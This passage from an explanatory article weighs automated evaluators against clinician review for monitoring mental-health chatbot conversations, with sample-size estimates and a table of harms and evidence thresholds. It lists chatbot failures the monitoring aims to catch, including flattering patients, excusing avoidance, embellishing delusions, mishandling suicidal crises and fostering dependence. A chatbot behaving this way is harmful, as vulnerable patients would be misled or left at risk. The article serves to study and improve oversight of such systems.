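Tracking also creates false alarms. If a service checks 1,000 patients every week and wrongly flags 1 per cent, therapists will receive ten mistaken warnings a week. Some will concern patients who wrote more often because they were having a bad month and the chatbot was helping.

### The case for letting software read first

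Defenders of evaluators can accept most of these faults and still argue that having clinicians read a random sample is worse. Suppose 100 of the week's 5,000 conversations contain a bad reply. An evaluator with 80 per cent sensitivity would flag 80 of them, while clinicians who read 100 random logs without error would find two on average.

The Ash study shows how much reading an automated evaluator can save. The evaluator flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations, and the live safety classifier had already detected 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344. At five minutes each, that takes about 29 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 20,000. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed, though Ash itself had given crisis resources in all but three of them.

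Defenders of automated evaluators also value their consistency. Fatigue doesn't affect an evaluator, so it applies the same standard to the first log and the five-thousandth. It also repeats the same mistake for every patient, but once somebody has found that mistake, correcting it by changing the prompt is easier than resolving disagreements among clinicians.

To find such mistakes, clinicians have to regularly read a random sample of logs without seeing the evaluator's scores. How well this check works depends on how common the fault is. If 5 per cent of conversations are poor, 600 random logs would contain about 30 poor ones. If the evaluator flagged 24 of those, its estimated sensitivity would be 80 per cent, with a plausible range from 61 to 92. This estimate is rough but useful, and a service could repeat the check every few months.

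The same 600 logs yield about six crises, as they did for Ash. Finding 100 would take about 10,000 random logs, or more than 800 hours of reading, which clinics using the same evaluator could share. Simulated crises can supply some of the missing cases, but only if real patients express themselves similarly, and Bentley's clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only somewhat realistic.

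### Which harms to trust it with

A single accuracy figure can't justify relying on an evaluator, because its performance varies so much from one fault to another. The last column of the table suggests what results would be good enough, but these thresholds are judgements, and a clinical director could reasonably set them higher.

| Harm | Evidence so far | Result that would justify relying on the evaluator |
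|---|---|---|
| The chatbot fails to suggest professional help | Near-perfect agreement with human raters on 64 replies to people with psychosis | Similar agreement on a few hundred of the service's own logs |
| The chatbot mishandles a suicidal crisis | 77 to 85% of high-harm ratings matched in simulations; all six real cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm flagged for Ash | At least 97 of 100 real crises flagged, which would put the true sensitivity above about 91% |
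| The chatbot flatters, excuses avoidance or embellishes a delusion | Kappa of 0.34 for embellished delusions; inflated scores for empathy | At least 80% of the faults in a blind random sample flagged, with the treatment plan in the prompt |
| Dependence or a false belief grows over weeks | Tests on single conversations only | Warnings that match clinicians' reading of whole patient histories, and that arrive early enough to act on |

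An evaluator could already take over the check for missing referrals, with occasional spot checks, because a missing referral is easy to define and see. It also makes sense to use an evaluator now as an additional reader for crises, since one found cases that Ash's live classifier had missed. But a service should not yet treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a patient is safe.

When checking for flattery and avoidance, clinicians can use the evaluator's scores to decide where to look first, but they have to rely much more on the random sample. A service that reads 100 logs a week might choose half of them from unflagged conversations with patients whose treatment includes exposure, since a kind reply can do these patients the most harm.

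Testing whether an evaluator can detect growing dependence needs a different kind of study. Researchers could follow several hundred consenting patients for six months, have clinicians read each patient's conversations in order, and record when the clinicians first became worried. They could then check whether the evaluator had flagged the patient by that date, and how many other patients it had flagged without cause. Until somebody does this, the treating clinician is better placed to notice dependence, because she can ask the patient who else they have talked to that week.
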